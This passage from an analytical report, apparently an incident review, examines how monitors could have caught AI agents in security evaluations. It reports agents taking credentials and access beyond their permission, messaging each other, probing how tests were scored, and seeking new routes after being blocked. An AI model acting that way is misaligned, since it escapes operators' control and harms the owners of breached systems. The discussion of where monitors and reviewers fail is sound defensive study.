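Scope checks work best because each of these agents took something it had no permission to take. These checks would have required better rules than the evaluators had written, especially at AISI, but would not have required knowing the agent's plans.

Goal inference does worst because the agent in the cryptocurrency case was doing exactly what its user had asked, as was the agent in the earlier case that took root access to change a timestamp. Inference would have been more useful with ExploitGym, because an agent that studies how a test is scored is no longer trying to attack its target program. A method such as InferAct, which compares the apparent task with the assigned one, might have detected the change.

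The assigned tasks in the tests at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic were attacks, so a monitor that looked for stages of intrusion, such as scanning, stolen logins and higher permissions, would have flagged much of the permitted work. Alert conditions tied to particular systems avoid this problem. An agent that gains an administrator account on the practice target may have succeeded at its task, but gaining one on the company's package server is a breach.

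Decoy credentials might also have worked well on agents that so readily tried every login they found. OpenAI is now adding such tripwires to its research systems. They would have caught the Hugging Face agents only if some of the agents had found a decoy before a real credential.

### Judging the missed signs fairly

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects any timeline of the incident, because whoever writes it chooses the entries by looking back from July 11. Staff on call in June saw the same signs among many others that led nowhere.

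OpenAI hasn't published how often such signs appear in harmless evaluations. Suppose one evaluation in 1,000 leads to a serious incident, and 90% of those would first produce findings like the ones of June 27. The probability of an incident after such a finding then depends almost entirely on the harmless evaluations:

| Harmless evaluations with similar findings | Probability of a serious incident |
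|---|---|
| 0.2% | 31% |
| 2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

If a pause costs $20,000 and would prevent a $2 million breach, the company should pause when the probability of a breach is above 1%. Pausing on June 27 would have been right if similar findings occurred in 2% of harmless evaluations, but not if they occurred in 20%.

On June 27, however, the staff had more evidence than an alert. A network scan is normal during a security test, but they also found that agents were exchanging messages and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. No ExploitGym task allowed either. The staff didn't have to predict anything to recognize this, so hindsight is a weaker defense of the decision to continue than of the failure to foresee the Hugging Face incident. The criticism is harder to justify for May 8, when the only traces were one failed request and a file the agent had left by accident.

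The published incidents can't supply the missing figures either, because companies choose which cases to disclose. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a further group from October, including two that the company rated critical and had not discovered or disclosed until months later. These reports help show what serious cases look like, but they don't include a comparable set of searches, tokens and accounts that turned out to be harmless, and they leave out incidents nobody has found yet.

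### OpenAI's replay of its production reviewer

In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, customers can have a second model review every action that needs higher permissions before the action runs. This reviewer can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. The ExploitGym agents didn't have this safeguard. After the incident, OpenAI tested the reviewer on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

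If so, every tested run would have received at least one flag, and probably several. Most monitors do worse on staged runs. But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were or when the first flag would have come. A reviewer could have flagged most of the dangerous actions, including the theft of credentials on July 11, and still missed the forbidden internet access on July 8.

The replay also covered only runs from the incident, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer would have interrupted agents that stayed within bounds. If 700 of 20,000 agents were attackers, a reviewer that flagged all of them and 1% of the other agents would raise 193 false alarms, and 78% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 10% of the others, it would raise 1,930 false alarms, and only 27% of its flags would be correct. A 10% rate is plausible in a test that asks for attacks. OpenAI reports that another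 of its production safeguards, which blocks dangerous security work, would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, so it would have stopped much of the test along with the break-in.

A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server, the real agents kept looking for other routes and found one within two days. A reviewer would have had to stop each new attempt, in runs that lasted for days with no user present to answer the reviewer's questions.

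Another preliminary experiment suggests that prevention may do more than detection. Models attacked infrastructure outside their task less than 1% as often with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex as with the sparse instructions it uses to evaluate research models. With the Codex setup, a reviewer would have far fewer attacks to catch. OpenAI could measure the reviewer's false alarms by replaying its existing records of the thousands of ExploitGym runs in which agents never found the message board.
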